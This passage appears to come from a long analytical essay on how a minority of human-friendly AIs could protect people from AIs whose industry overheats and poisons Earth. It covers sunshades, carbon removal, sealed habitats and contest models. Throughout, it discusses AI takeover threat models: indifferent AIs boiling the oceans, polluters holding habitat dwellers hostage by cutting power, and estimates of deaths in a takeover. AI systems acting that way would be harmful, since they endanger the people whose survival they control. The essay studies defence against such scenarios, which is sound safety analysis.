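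An 11-million-tonne shade of Angel's type would cancel the heat at the 1% line. If a tenth of the launch energy went into the shade's motion, a minority with a tenth of the industry could launch all of it with the energy it uses in 16 hours. The minority would lack rockets and film factories, though, and would have to start building them several doublings earlier.

Travel time is also a problem. In Fuglesang and García de Herreros Miciano's plan, sunlight pushes 1.5 billion sailcraft into position, which saves fuel but takes about 600 days. Heat that doubles every year would more than triple in that time. If faster engines cut the trip to 60 days, the heat would grow by only 12%.

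A shade could partly pay for itself if the minority built it from solar panels. At a kilogram per square metre, panels are heavy enough to stay close to L1, where a smaller shade is enough. *Optimal Sunshade Configurations for Space-Based Geoengineering near the Sun-Earth L1 Point* (Sánchez and McInnes, 2015) gives 2.6 million square kilometres for 1.7% dimming at that distance, or about 1.5 million for 1%. Panels covering the smaller area would weigh 1.5 billion tonnes and produce about 0.4 PW for industry in space, over three times what the minority uses at the 1% line. They would be much harder to launch than film, but the minority could sell the power, or offer it to polluters in return for moving off the planet.

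### Where shading stops working

Shade reduces the light that reaches plants. Greenhouse growers estimate that 1% less light reduces the harvest by 0.5% to 1%. Farming could therefore survive 10% dimming, though ecosystems might change in ways that nobody has tested. At 50% dimming, there would be much less food and probably widespread loss of wild plants.

A shade that let visible light through and blocked the rest would do better. Visible light is the part plants use, and it carries a little under half of the Sun's energy, so this shade could in principle cancel about 60 PW of waste heat without dimming the light that plants need. It would need about twice the area of a shade that blocks all sunlight, because each square metre would remove only about half as much heat. But the industry reaches 60 PW little more than two doublings after the 10% line. At 1,000 watts per square metre, its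 facilities would then cover two-fifths of the world's land. After one more doubling, no shade could block enough sunlight to offset the waste heat.

Even a shade of the right size leaves the climate somewhat altered. In climate simulations that Sánchez and McInnes cite, 1.7% less sunlight offset the average warming from doubled carbon dioxide but left high latitudes too warm and the subtropics too cool. In their own deliberately simple climate model, with fixed winds and clouds, two smaller discs moving in controlled orbits reduced these differences without using more shade in total. Factory heat would be harder to offset than warming from carbon dioxide, because factories release it at particular places. A city downwind of a large industrial region could become unlivable while Earth's average temperature stayed normal.

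### Cleaning the air

Removing carbon dioxide from the air takes a lot of energy because only about one molecule in 2,400 is carbon dioxide. Physicist David Keith, who founded the company Carbon Engineering, and his colleagues used pilot-plant and other data in 2018 to calculate that a full-size plant would use 8.8 gigajoules (GJ) of natural gas per tonne captured. The theoretical minimum is about 0.45 GJ.

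At 8.8 GJ per tonne, removing the 37 billion tonnes of CO2 that people emit each year would take about 10 TW, half of all the energy they use. If polluters kept today's fuels, a minority with a tenth of the industry would need more than four times its energy supply to clean up after the rest. At the theoretical minimum, it would need about a quarter of its supply. Shading the planet would take far less energy relative to the warming it offsets.

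Removing carbon dioxide also releases waste heat. If carbon dioxide had risen by 56%, enough to heat Earth as much as the 1% line does, the excess would be about 1,900 billion tonnes. Removing it all in one year would release heat at about 0.5 PW, more than two-fifths of the 1% line. If the minority spread the work over ten years, removal would release heat at a tenth of that rate. Removal is still worthwhile, because a tonne of carbon dioxide traps as much heat in about five months as its removal releases, and it would otherwise stay in the air for centuries.

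A shade can cancel the same warming with much less energy. That tonne traps roughly 650 watts, which takes about six grams of Angel's film to offset. Launching six grams takes less than a thousandth of the energy needed to remove the tonne. Angel projected that the film would last 50 years, so the minority would have to replace it several times before the gas was gone, but shading would still take far less energy than removal. It makes sense to shade first and leave most of the removal until the polluters have stopped emitting.

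Shade does not remove gases that poison people or acidify the sea. For a long-lived poison, moving the air may take most of the energy needed for removal. Carbon capture plants need a pressure difference of around 100 pascals to push air through their filters. At that pressure, pushing a volume equal to the whole atmosphere through once takes about 13 TW for a year. This would remove at most 63% of the poison, because clean air keeps mixing with dirty air. An industry at the 1% line could supply that much energy, and a minority with a tenth of that industry would use about 11% of its energy. Today's industry would need two-thirds of its energy. These figures cover only the fans and assume that a filter that catches the poison is available.

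### If the shade fails

A film of a few grams per square metre tears easily. The balance near L1 is also unstable, so a shade drifts away unless something steers it. Radiation wears out the material too. *Performance of Solar-Sail Materials at the Photo-Gravitational Equilibrium Point L1* (Coco, Matonti and colleagues, 2026) models this wear for solar sails. A swarm can lose many members without much harm. But if they all run the same software, a saboteur who corrupts it could scatter the whole swarm, and the minority would have to deter this with the kind of penalties discussed in the previous section.

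The danger if the shade fails depends on how much heat it was cancelling. If it failed at the 1% line, the upper ocean would take nearly three years to warm by 1 K. At 10%, the upper ocean would warm by about 5 K during the 600 days replacements would take to arrive, even if the polluters stopped growing on the day of the failure. These figures leave out heat that sinks deeper into the ocean, which would slow the warming. Land would warm faster than the sea, and crops and forests would have no time to adapt.

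Researchers call such a jump a termination shock. Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that countries would have strong reasons to prevent it, and that no country could end the cooling alone if many of them could keep it going. They consider the risk "significantly overestimated" because countries could take precautions and make the system resilient, according to McSweeney's (2018) Carbon Brief article *Solar geoengineering*.

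That is persuasive for a world of governments that all want to avoid sudden warming, but less so here, because AIs that can tolerate the heat have little reason to repair the shade. The friendly minority would have to provide the backups itself, and it could build a complete spare shade at 9 grams per kilowatt. It would have to keep the spares near L1, not on the ground. As a stopgap, the minority could spray sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere to form droplets that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put up about 15 million tonnes, and its cooling effect was briefly slightly larger than the heating at the 1% line. Offsetting ten times that heating would take considerably more than ten times the sulfur, because crowded droplets merge and fall out sooner.

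### Who sets the temperature

This section has so far assumed that the polluters accept whatever temperature the minority chooses. In 2015, the economist Martin Weitzman considered a case where cooling the planet costs almost nothing and countries want different temperatures. The country that wants the most cooling provides it, and the others get more than they wanted. He called that country the free driver, by contrast with the free rider, who lets others pay. Parker, Horton and Keith note in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018) that some researchers doubt a single country could keep this up for long if others opposed it. A coalition or a major power is more plausible.

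Being the free driver helps the friendly minority because it can protect people without anyone's consent. But a polluter might want Earth even colder, because computers and power plants shed heat more easily in cold surroundings and frozen oceans need not harm machines. If a tenth of the industry can afford to cool the planet, the other nine tenths can too.

Parker and colleagues examine how an opponent of cooling could counteract it, which they call counter-geoengineering. The opponent could warm the planet by releasing a strong greenhouse gas or metal-coated particles that trap heat. Or it could disable the cooling agent, for instance by making sulfur droplets clump together and fall. They think a threat to do this is credible only if it costs little compared with the harm the opponent expects from the cooling, has tolerable side effects, and wears off about as fast as the cooling itself.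 Sulfur hexafluoride fails the last condition because it stays in the air too long. Difluoromethane, which lasts about five years, is a better candidate.

Parker and colleagues then describe a simple game in which country A decides whether to cool the planet and country B decides whether to cancel the cooling. A would gain from cooling that B didn't cancel, B would rather cancel it than live with it, and both would prefer no cooling to cooling that B cancels. A expects B to cancel any cooling, so it does nothing, which in effect gives B a veto. They warn that the same capabilities could instead lead to dangerous brinkmanship.

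A polluter that doesn't care about the temperature would have no such veto over a sunshade, because it would gain nothing by using resources to cancel the shade. It might still threaten to cancel it to extort the minority. But the minority would be less ready than country A to back down, because people would die without the shade and even a partly cancelled one might save some of them. The game fits better if country A is a polluter that wants to freeze Earth. The minority could make the attempt pointless by keeping a stock of short-lived greenhouse gas ready.

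Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, let two countries choose how much to cool or warm the planet at the same time. Country *i* changes the temperature by *gᵢ*, so the total change is *T* = *g*_A + *g*_B. It wants a total change of *Tᵢ*, and its payoff is

−(*b*/2)(*Tᵢ* − *T*)² − (*c*/2)*gᵢ*²

The first term is the harm from a temperature the country doesn't want, and the second is the cost of its own intervention. Suppose A wants 6 degrees of cooling, B wants none, and *b* is ten times *c*. If the countries can only cool the planet, A cools it by 5.5 degrees and B cannot reverse it. If they can also warm it, A's best choice is to cool by 31 degrees while B warms by 29. The planet ends up 2.9 degrees cooler, and both countries are worse off than if neither had intervened. Cheaper technology worsens this escalation because each country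 can then afford a larger intervention to counter the other.

Heyen and colleagues call this outcome a climate clash. Fear of it can lead countries to agree either to choose the cooling jointly or to ban intervention altogether. Whether the result is a clash, joint cooling or a ban depends mainly on how far apart the preferred temperatures are. When only cooling is possible, both kinds of agreement are weak, and the ban never has both countries' support. The model assumes that each side chooses rationally, cares only about temperature and cost, and doesn't attack the other's equipment. It also leaves out growing waste heat. A ban may be a reasonable compromise for two countries, but on a planet where industry keeps doubling, it would leave people without their shade.

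### What the operator should watch

Temperature is a poor guide for whoever runs the shade, because it stays normal until the heat outgrows the shade. The operator has to compare the shade in place and in transit with the heat there will be when the last shipment arrives. If the trip takes 600 days and heat output doubles every year, an industry at 1.2 PW already needs enough shade for 3.7 PW. If the ratio of shade to future heat falls for several months in a row, the minority is losing, even in a cool year.

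The operator should also calculate how much Earth would warm if an accident or a saboteur destroyed the whole shade. Another warning sign would be a steady rise in the share of the minority's output that goes into shade. If the cost per kilowatt is constant, this happens when the polluters grow faster than the minority. For the air, the warning sign is a pollutant concentration that keeps rising while the removal plants run at full capacity.

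The dimming sets the clearest deadline. If waste heat is still doubling every year when the shade blocks 10% of sunlight, the shade will have to block 40% two years later and 80% a year after that. Even a shade that lets visible light through can't block much more than half. People would need somewhere else to live within about three years, and the minority would have to start building it before crops showed any sign of harm.

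## Moving people into sealed habitats

A minority of friendly AIs that can't keep the outdoors livable can still keep people alive in sealed habitats. The polluters don't have to agree to this, and the minority doesn't have to grow as fast as they do, as it would to shade the Earth or repair the air, because the number of people to protect stays roughly the same while the polluters' industry doubles. But almost all other life on Earth would be lost.

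### Earth, shelters and uploads

Greenblatt writes in notes for Redwood Research that sheltering people would take AIs fewer resources than preserving Earth, and that uploading them (making digital copies of their minds) would take fewer still. AIs that cared very slightly about humans might therefore boil the oceans but keep everyone alive in shelters or as uploads.

People in shelters would lose the outdoors and nearly all wild plants and animals. The human-friendly AIs could store seeds and frozen embryos and build indoor parks, but a coral reef or a migrating herd needs far more room than people do.

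Uploads would lose their bodies as well, and people disagree about whether they would be alive. Greenblatt counts uploaded people as survivors if they agreed to the procedure or would be fine with it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. Anyone who thinks a copy of a mind is a different person would say they had all died. The disagreement affects his estimate that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, because he counts everyone in a shelter and every willing upload as a survivor. One reader of his notes also doubted that the uploads would be any good, because he expected an AI with a slightly distorted concern for humans to run crude simulations of people who praised it around the clock.

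Nobody can upload a person yet. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone is not enough to run a mind. Advanced AIs might learn how to upload people, but a minority that has to start building soon can't count on that, so it has to plan habitats for people with biological bodies.

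### What closed habitats have achieved

Engineers have tested closed habitats since the 1960s, mostly to prepare for life in space. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes an underground steel structure in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where crews of two or three lived for up to six months at a time between 1972 and 1984. Biosphere 2 in Arizona was far larger, with a farm, a small rainforest and a small ocean under 1.27 hectares of glass. Eight people lived in it from September 1991 to September 1993. Beihang University ran a 105-day experiment with three people at China's Lunar Palace 1 in 2014. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment there, in which four people lived for 370 days.

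Air caused the most trouble in Biosphere 2. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, reports that oxygen fell from 20.9% to about 14.4% in 475 days. Microbes in the soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the microbes' carbon dioxide and turned it into calcium carbonate, so the plants couldn't use that carbon dioxide to make oxygen. By January 1993, each breath contained about as much oxygen as it would at an altitude of 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump in more from outside.

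A small habitat also leaves little time to correct mistakes. Earth's soils hold about twice as much carbon as its air, but the soil in Biosphere 2 held about 5,000 times as much as the air inside. Nelson (2018), one of the eight inhabitants, recalls in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* that carbon dioxide could change by 600 to 700 parts per million in a single day, more than outdoor air contains in total. In the darker months, the inhabitants kept carbon dioxide down by pruning plants that would quickly grow back, storing the cuttings and stopping composting.

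The habitats have done less well with food. In the first two months at BIOS-3, crops supplied only about a fifth of the crew's calories. The Institute of Biophysics, which owns the facility, says on its web page *BIOS-3* that the crews ate dried meat from outside and that part of their waste was dried and stored instead of recycled. Lunar Palace 1 did better. Beihang University reports that the habitat recycled 97% of the materials people need, a measure called material closure, in 2014 and 98.2% in the 370-day run. The longer run regenerated all the oxygen and water but only 73% of the food by dry weight. The missing 27% is almost 50 kilograms per person per year, or nearly 400 million tonnes a year for eight billion people.

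The International Space Station recycles water with machines instead of plants. NASA wants life support systems for long journeys to recover close to 98% of the water, and the station reached that level in 2023. At that rate, it loses about 2% of its water in each cycle, so without deliveries half would be gone after about 34 cycles. The station recovers only about half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide its crew breathes out, and nearly all the food comes from Earth.

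None of these habitats has come close to running for generations without supplies. The longest closed run lasted two years, and nobody has been born in one. Allen, Nelson and Alling (2003) write in *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics* that Biosphere 2's founders planned a century of experiments. It ran as a closed system for about three years in total before new managers ended the second crew's stay. It had 120 pumps, 50 air handlers and a machine shop for repairs, but it couldn't make a new pump from raw materials, and it couldn't make computer chips at all. Dempster adds that experiments would have to last for years or decades to rule out slow poisoning, crop pests and the loss of species the system depends on.

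An enclave on Earth could manage with less recycling than a base on the Moon. Machines can extract oxygen and water even from hot or dirty air, and a friendly minority of AIs would have factories that could send spare parts. Perfect recycling would matter only if the outside air became too poisonous to clean or somebody cut off the deliveries.

### Power for food and cooling

A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is about 100 watts. If crops grown under lamps turn 1% of the electricity into food, each person needs 10 kW, and eight billion people need 80 TW. That is four times the energy humanity uses today, but only about 7% of what industry uses at the 1% line and 0.7% at the 10% line.

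BIOS-3 needed much more, about 400 kW, mostly for xenon lamps over 63 square metres of crops. Based on the yields that Salisbury and colleagues list for the two-person run, the expected harvest was roughly 3,500 kilocalories a day, or 170 watts, so about 0.04% of the electricity became food. The lamps caused most of this waste. Good modern LEDs could give the crops the same light with about 21 kW if nearly all the light fell on the leaves. The efficiency would then be 0.8%, so 1% seems slightly optimistic but not unreasonable.

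People might not need crops for most of their calories. Companies already grow protein-rich bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity, a process that stores about a fifth of the electricity as food energy. At that efficiency, food would take 0.5 kW per person. But nobody has spent years living mainly on these bacteria, so it would be risky to build habitats for eight billion people on the assumption that they could.

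All the electricity used inside becomes heat, which the habitat has to get rid of. BIOS-3 used water from the Yenisei River for this. If the surroundings are hotter than the habitat, it needs a heat pump, a machine that works like a refrigerator. To remove heat *Q* from a space at temperature *T*_in and release it at *T*_out, even an ideal one needs the power

*W* = *Q* × (*T*_out − *T*_in)/*T*_in

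with temperatures in kelvin. At 25°C inside and 100°C outside, it needs 2.5 kW to remove 10 kW. Real heat pumps typically need about twice the ideal power, so 5 kW is more realistic.

People also need power for homes, air, water and workshops. If we add 2.5 kW per person for this, which is the average person's total energy use today, the habitat has to remove 12.5 kW of heat per person, and the cooling itself uses another 6.3 kW. The total is about 19 kW per person, or 150 TW for everyone. That is an eighth of all industry's energy at the 1% line and just over 1% at the 10% line. The total is pessimistic because it assumes 100°C outside, and outdoor temperatures at the 10% line would be well below that. At 40°C outside, cooling would take about 1.3 kW per person.

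Growing crops in sunlight would save the power needed for lamps but let in more heat. Biosphere 2 had about 275 square metres of farmland per inhabitant. If an average of 120 watts per square metre came through the glass, each person's share of the farm would collect 33 kW of heat. At 40°C outside, removing that heat would take about 3 kW of power, much less than lighting and cooling a farm under lamps. At 100°C it would take almost 17 kW, slightly more than the farm under lamps would need. The minority could start with greenhouses and move the crops underground as the planet warmed.

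### Building fast enough

Energy becomes easier to find as the industry grows, but construction is the harder problem because so little time is left by then. If each person needs 10 tonnes of steel for housing, farms and machinery, roughly the amount in use per inhabitant in a rich country, eight billion people need 80 billion tonnes. That is over 40 years of world production at today's rate.

If an industry's output doubles at regular intervals, its total output to date equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times of production at the current rate. If output doubles every year, that is less than a year and a half of current production. Starting early therefore adds less than one might expect, because the early factories were small.

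Suppose steel production grows in step with energy use, and a minority with a tenth of the industry has always put half its steel into habitats. Its habitats can hold about 800 million people at the 1% line and about 4 billion at the 5% line, where many people can't go outdoors. They can't hold everyone until the 10% line. This assumes that the minority keeps growing as fast as the polluters while giving away half its steel, which is doubtful. If the industry doubled every ten years, the minority would have ten times as much steel at each line and could house everyone before the 1% line.

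Excavation is an obstacle as well as steel. Lunar Palace 1 has 125 cubic metres per crew member. Giving eight billion people that much space underground would mean digging out 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock, which weighs about 27 times as much as all the minerals, fuel and crops that people now extract in a year. Larger habitats could share equipment and use less of everything per person, though they would need corridors, hospitals and schools that a crew of four can do without.

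People would also have to agree to go. Moving them would be safest while the weather was still pleasant, but many would refuse to leave home then. If most people waited until the heat was dangerous, billions would need transport within a year or two. The friendly AIs could make the habitats attractive enough that some people moved early, or build them under existing cities so that the move was short.

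### Where to put the habitats

An underground habitat, an undersea one and one in space would each be vulnerable in different places.

| Site | What an attacker must do | What a defender must guard |
|---|---|---|
| Underground | Cut the power, block the heat outlets or collapse the tunnels | Power plants, outlets, air intakes and entrances |
| Undersea | Breach the hull or cut the power | The hull on all sides, cables and supply craft |
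| Orbit | Put fast-moving debris in the habitat's path | The hull, the radiators and the space around them |
| The Moon | Carry weapons there and hit the power plants or radiators | Power plants, radiators, landing sites and the approaches from space |

Rock is good protection against weapons and weather. Heat takes around three years to travel through 10 metres of it and around 300 years to travel through 100 metres. The weak point of an underground habitat is its own heat. At 19 kW per person, a city of a million people releases 19 GW, and its outlets would be easy to find in infrared satellite images. The minority couldn't hide all the outlets, even if it built many.

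Undersea habitats are easier to cool. Water in the deep ocean is only a few degrees above freezing and would stay cold long after the surface had warmed, so the habitats would need ordinary water pumps instead of heat pumps. Heat released there by all eight billion people would warm the whole ocean by less than a thousandth of a degree a year. But at a depth of 1,000 metres, the pressure is about 100 times that of the air at sea level, so a hole that would be a nuisance underground could kill everyone in an undersea compartment.

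A habitat in orbit is unaffected by Earth's climate and can radiate its heat to space, but it has no natural cover, and anyone can calculate its path in advance. A kilogram of debris that hits it at 10 kilometres a second carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. The habitat also needs several tonnes of shielding per square metre against cosmic rays, unless the inhabitants accept a higher risk of cancer.

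On the Moon, a few metres of soil would stop radiation and most debris, and an ordinary spacecraft takes about three days to arrive, which gives the defenders some warning. According to Nelson's *Biosphere 2's Lessons about Living on Earth and in Space* (2021), transport costs would severely limit the first bases. They would begin by recycling air and water and only gradually grow more of their food. Nobody knows whether children would develop normally in a sixth of Earth's gravity.

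Neither orbit nor the Moon has room for everyone at first. Industry at the 1% line could launch 6 billion tonnes a year, but even at that rate, lifting 10 tonnes for each of eight billion people would take over 13 years. Most people would therefore have to shelter on Earth. The minority would need to protect them from accidental damage as well as attack, because a polluter with no hostility toward the inhabitants might still mine the ore around their tunnels.

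In an online discussion of worlds with many AIs, one participant proposed founding a colony much farther away, on the Moon, on Mars or near Jupiter. It would be settled by enhanced humans or uploads, and all available resources would go into defending it. Humanity would then survive as a species even if Earth exploded.

Settling a small group off Earth as insurance would take little launch capacity. Ten thousand settlers with 100 tonnes of equipment each come to a million tonnes, which a minority with a tenth of the launch capacity above could lift in less than a day. But nearly everyone alive would stay behind, so a minority that cares about living people and not just the species could only treat this as a supplement.

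Distance would also protect the colony only for a while. A polluter on Earth has little reason to interfere with Jupiter's moons, and an attack would take months or years to arrive. But if industry later spreads through the solar system, the colony would be a small settlement in the way of much larger neighbors. Sunlight near Jupiter is about 27 times weaker than near Earth, so a solar-powered colony would probably grow more slowly than those neighbors. It would need nuclear power, or an agreement with the other AIs made before they arrived.

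### When a habitat is failing

A habitat can look healthy for years because it leaks. Dempster describes the level *C* of a gas inside with the equation

*dC*/*dt* = *r*(*C*ₐ − *C*) + *f*

where *C*ₐ is the level outside, *r* is the fraction of the air that leaks and is replaced each day, and *f* is the daily change caused by whatever happens inside. Biosphere 2 lost an average of 140 parts per million of oxygen a day and exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside in a year, so the loss was plain to see. If it had exchanged 1% a day, oxygen would have settled at about 19.5%, and Dempster calculates that the decline could have gone unnoticed.

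If people test an enclave while the outside air is still good, they could miss a similar fault until the air turns bad and they seal the leaks. The minority should therefore seal its habitats tightly well before it has to, and record all the oxygen, water and food that goes in. If a habitat needs more of these from outside each month for the same number of people, its closure is falling. The trials should start early, because Biosphere 2's oxygen took 475 days to fall to its lowest level. In that time, an industry that doubles every year would grow to nearly two and a half times its size.

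The supply of parts needs the same attention, because even machines that last longer than planned can need new parts. The space station's brine processor, which recovers water left over from urine treatment, began as a one-year demonstration and was still working after three years, according to *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24*. Astronauts still have to replace its filters and the bladder that holds the brine. The minority could measure each habitat's dependence by how long it would last if deliveries stopped. A habitat becomes less safe if that time shortens because more people have moved in or because it has switched to machines that only outside factories can make, even if nothing has broken.

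This dependence makes the inhabitants hostages. Enclaves weaken one threat a polluter can make against humans, because a single poison can't reach people in a thousand separate sealed habitats. But they also gather people in known places where they can't survive without power. In three deliberate power cuts at Lunar Palace 1, carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million per hour. At 300 an hour, air that starts at 600 parts per million passes the US workplace limit after about 15 hours. It reaches 40,000, which US safety officials class as immediately dangerous, after five or six days. People in a more crowded habitat would have less time.

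Small habitats limit how many people a polluter can threaten at once, but large ones can more easily make their own parts. A reasonable compromise might be clusters of small habitats that share factories but have separate power and air. Each habitat would need enough stored oxygen, carbon dioxide absorbers and backup power to last until the minority could restore the habitat's supplies. If help takes ten days to arrive and the air lasts for five, a polluter that can cut the power can hold the residents hostage.

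## The share of total power that protection would take

On the simplest view, a friendly minority of any size will do, because a party can keep its share of power by doing whatever its rivals do. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated this idea for humans competing with AIs that don't share their goals. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains it about as much flexible influence, meaning power it can later use for any purpose. If humans and the AIs on their side start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the universe's. By the same reasoning, a friendly minority that starts with a tenth should keep a tenth.

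The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. If both players in a two-player game have the same moves and an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. Otherwise, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the second player's strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. The proof requires only that both players have the same options, not that either copies the other. Christiano's argument likewise requires the two sides' options to be about equally good.

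### Where copying fails

Christiano listed eleven ways his assumption could fail, and it fails here because of the fourth, human fragility. People need breathable air, food and mild weather, but machines don't. If a polluter's furnaces overheat the planet, the minority can keep its share of industry by building just as many of its own, but that will make the planet even hotter for people.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai complained that people, including himself, used the assumption in two senses. As defined, it only concerns how much influence a group keeps, but people sometimes also take it to mean that keeping this influence leads to a good outcome. On a shared planet, the minority could keep a tenth of total power and later own a tenth of the galaxy, even if no humans survived.

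To support the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano relied on a result by Jessica Taylor about groups of players dividing a fixed total. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that her argument needs zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is always another's gain. In real conflicts, one side can also threaten to destroy something valuable, and the minority cannot copy a polluter's threats against humans.

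Copying also works better for the larger side, because AIs with nine tenths of the industry can do anything that AIs with one tenth can do, at nine times the scale. The minority can match any single rival of its own size, but it can't copy a trade embargo by everyone else or a project that takes half the world's steel. Polluters that act together are therefore the greatest threat to it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went further than Christiano. He thought that the exceptions on Christiano's list made the assumption almost completely false, and that researchers shouldn't spend time on it. AIs that don't care about humans can use wars, pandemics, food shortages or the removal of oxygen from the air against people, who can't do the same to them. The human side may also quarrel, obey laws that its rivals ignore, or make its own AIs safer by making them weaker. Byrnes did find it plausible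 that a side with half of all resources would keep half of the future if the assumption held.

Christiano has said that he meant the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise for the sake of argument, so he and Byrnes may disagree more about what is worth studying than about the facts. Byrnes is right about the atmosphere, at least, because a livable climate can't be divided in proportion to power, and the minority can't secure a share of one by copying the majority's strategies.

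Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. He gives four reasons: attack may be easier than defense, humans may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, the good AIs may lack resources, and the only adequate defense may be to stop anyone from building bad AIs. The second problem may not apply to the friendly minority, because it already holds power of its own. It is too late to stop bad AIs from being built, since the polluters already exist. The remaining questions are how difficult defense is and what resources the friendly minority has for it.

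### The share that wins a contest

Economists have a standard formula for conflicts in which spending more improves a party's chances without guaranteeing that it wins. Gordon Tullock used it to study lobbying, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to war. If the minority has a share *s* of total power and everyone else uses the rest against it, the minority wins with probability

*P* = (*bs*)^*m* / [(*bs*)^*m* + (1 − *s*)^*m*]

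The number *b* measures how much more efficiently the minority uses its resources than its opponents do. If it can offset one unit of their resources with a tenth of a unit of its own, *b* is 10. The number *m* measures how much being stronger raises a side's chance of winning. When *m* is 1, a side with twice the effective strength of its opponent wins two times out of three. When *m* is 2, it wins four times out of five, and when *m* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

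To win 90% of the time, the minority needs odds of 9 to 1, so *bs*/(1 − *s*) must equal 9 if *m* is 1 and 3 if *m* is 2. This gives the following shares of total power.

| Cost advantage *b* | Share needed if *m* = 1 | Share needed if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (defense costs ten times as much) | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 47% | 23% |
| 100 | 8% | 3% |

A party needs at least half of total power to reach a 90% chance in the first two rows, but only a few percent in the last row. So whether a minority can protect people depends far more on *b* than on whether it holds, say, 10% or 15% of total power. Nobody knows *b* or *m* for a conflict between industrial AIs.

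Figures from past conflicts differ widely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites an old military rule of thumb that an invading army needs to be three times as large as the defending one. If we treat this as *b* = 3, the minority needs 75% of total power when *m* is 1 and 50% when *m* is 2, which is still too much for a minority. In computer security, people commonly believe the attacker has the advantage, though experts don't agree on this either.

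The value of *b* also depends on the kind of damage. With cheap launches, shading Earth costs about a hundredth as much as the plants whose heat it cancels, so *b* is about 100. Removing carbon dioxide with existing methods takes roughly half as much energy as people get by emitting it, so *b* is about 2.

*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) studies the extreme case in which the side that makes the greater effort always wins. The more effort the defender puts into resisting, the less a captured territory is worth to the attacker, because the fighting destroys part of its value. Even if effort is equally hard for both sides, the defender is more than twice as likely to win. The minority can't count on this advantage, because a polluter doesn't want to own a livable climate and so doesn't care how much of it the conflict destroys.

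Intermediate values of *b* might be the most dangerous. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is much easier than attack. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be small and quick. They do worst when neither is much easier, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and the wars that still break out are long and destructive. Humans would be living on the battlefield, so a long war between evenly matched AIs could kill them whichever side won.

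The formula is too pessimistic about the minority in one respect. It assumes that all the other AIs unite and devote all their power to the conflict, but real polluters would spend most of their resources on growing and competing with each other. If they used only a tenth of their power against the minority, the minority would benefit as much as if *b* were ten times larger.

It is too optimistic in another way, because the minority may have to win more than once. If it faced a new contest every year and had a 90% chance of winning each, it would win ten in a row only 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of winning all ten, it would need about a 99% chance each year. With *b* at 10, that takes 90% of total power if *m* is 1 and 49% if *m* is 2. With *b* at 100, it takes 49% if *m* is 1 and 9% if *m* is 2.

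### When one failure is enough

The minority may also face many attackers at once. If each of 100 attackers has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the minority stops all of them only 37% of the time.

How bad this is depends on the kind of harm. In 1983, Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying round island where each citizen owns a slice of land and builds a dike along that slice's coast. The island is only as safe as its lowest dike, so one careless citizen can flood the whole island. He contrasted this with cases in which everyone's contributions add up.

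The harm from waste heat depends on the total released. If the minority stops 99 of 100 equal polluters, it stops 99% of the heat, and the last polluter does little harm for now. But a single polluter that releases enough of a long-lived poison can kill people everywhere. Rapid growth makes the two kinds of harm more alike, because a remaining polluter with 1% of the industry needs to double fewer than seven times to replace all the heat that the minority stopped.

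When one failure is fatal, the shares in the table above are much too low. Suppose the polluters form 100 equal attackers, and the minority must divide its forces equally against them. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. With *b* at 100, this takes 90% of total power if *m* is 1 and 24% if *m* is 2. Against a single united opponent, a 90% chance takes only 8% and 3%.

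Even a large majority of resources doesn't guarantee safety from a single strike. Christiano gives the example of humans with 99% of all resources. One reader objected that a hostile AI with the other 1% might wipe them out this way, especially if they didn't know it existed. The humans might be strong enough to do the same to the AI, but they would have to find it first.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, is more hopeful about large numbers of attackers. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, considers AI agents that each try a different way into a computer network, which the defender protects with *n* layers of defense. If every layer fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attacks gets through is

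*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*

Two layers that each fail a tenth of the time produce the 1% chance in the example above. A third layer gives the defender a 90% chance of stopping all 100 attackers, and a fourth raises it to 99%. Each additional layer offsets a tenfold increase in attackers, so the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attackers.

Layers also help against attackers who learn from their failures. In another of Lohn's examples, breaking each of 15 layers takes about 20 attempts, every attempt carries a 5% risk of discovery, and the defender repairs all the damage once it discovers an attacker. Even with 100,000 attackers, there is less than a 5% chance that any of them gets through. Doubling the layers to 30 cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

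Speed matters more than numbers in these models. Suppose there are 20 layers, and the defender usually takes about as long to discover an intruder as the intruder takes to get past one layer. If the attackers become twice as fast and the defender doesn't, each attack becomes about 22,000 times as likely to succeed. A minority whose inspectors fail to keep up with the polluters could lose its protection suddenly.

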